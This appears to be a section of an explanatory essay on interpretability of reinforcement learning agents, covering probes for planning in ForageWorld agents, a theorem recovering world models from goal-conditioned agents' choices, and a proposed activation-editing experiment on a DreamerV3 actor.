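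In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to the open-ended tasks in which people might want to read an agent's plans. Their recurrent agents have no world model and act in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid with food, water and predators. They see only a 9 by 11 window of the grid at a time. After exploring a new landscape, the agents returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents with a feedforward network in place of the recurrent memory performed much worse.

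To look for a planning horizon, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future from its 512 memory units. They compared the decoder with a baseline derived from how far the agent typically moves. This design can show that the agent's memory correlates with its future position, but not that its actions depend on a plan. An agent walking steadily north will probably be further north in ten steps, and a decoder could learn to predict that from the agent's current position and heading. Some of the agents were also trained to predict their own position, which encourages their memory to represent it. Testing for dependence would require editing the decoded destination and recording whether the agent goes somewhere else.

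### A world model recovered from choices

The Sokoban weights show that a network trained without a world model can learn part of one. Murphy describes a broader theoretical result, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider credit to Jonathan Richens and colleagues, that covers any sufficiently general goal-directed agent.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a route from any state to any other, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent accepts goals as input, including goals made of many steps in sequence. For every goal up to a given length, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

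The model can then be worked out from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. An inspector asks the agent to try it ten times and achieve either at most k openings or more than k, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these results. An ideal agent picks the likelier one. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent chooses "more than k" when k = 6 and "at most k" when k = 7. From this switch, the inspector can conclude that the agent acts as though the door opens about 70% of the time. The estimate is more precise with longer goals and less precise with a less reliable agent. The guarantee does not hold for agents that only need to achieve immediate goals.

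The proof does not cover a Dreamer actor that learned from one reward, because that actor does not accept goals as an input. The proof shows that the agent's choices determine a model, but it does not guarantee that a probe could find the model in the network's activations, since the network may have no separate part that represents it.

Where a policy does contain a world model, it can differ from the explicit one for several reasons:

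- **Age.** In the town with two bus lines, the explicit model can learn that the lines have swapped their last stops while the policy's choices still imply the old routes.
- **Content.** A policy needs only the distinctions that affect its choices, whereas DreamerV3's model also has to reconstruct images.
- **Accuracy.** Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for agents that earn high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. The policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for the model's errors, or the agents may have learned shortcuts specific to the task.

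If the policy compensates in this way, correcting the explicit model would not show what the agent expects. The two models could even make opposite predictions about the same action.

### The missing Dreamer experiment

The Leela studies probe and edit the kind of network that AlphaZero uses as its prior. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published comparable work on the actor of a Dreamer-type agent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for example, trained their probes on the latent state, not the actor.

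The Sokoban results may not carry over to Dreamer. A DRC agent stores its plan in a memory shaped by its reward training. Dreamer's actor is a feedforward network with no memory of its own, and its training does not shape the latent state. The actor would have to recompute any plan in its few layers at every step. That leaves little room for search, although the actor could still compute where the agent is heading.

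An experiment could combine the methods from Sokoban with the revaluation test:

1. Train a DreamerV3 agent on levels where two routes lead to the same goal, and record the activations in each layer of the actor.
2. Train probes on those layers to predict the agent's later positions. Train the same probes on the latent state and on an untrained actor for comparison. If the latent state gives equally good predictions, the probes may be decoding the situation rather than a plan.
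3. At each step, add the probe's weights for the other route to the actor's activations, without touching the latent state. Use random edits of the same size as a control, and count how often the agent completes the other route.
4. Freeze the actor and let the world model learn that one route is now blocked. Compare the decoded route with the agent's actual route and with the choice of a planner that uses the updated model.

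If the edits in step 3 redirect the agent, its choice depends on a predicted destination, which is the second sense of intention. Step 4 would then show whether that destination follows the current world model or the one in which the actor trained. As in the revaluation test, step 4 should also be run on a control copy that trains for equally long on unblocked levels.

If the edits do nothing, the actor may map situations to moves without planning. But the probe may have found the wrong activations, as it partly did in Sokoban, so the researchers should try patching individual units before concluding that the actor has no plan.
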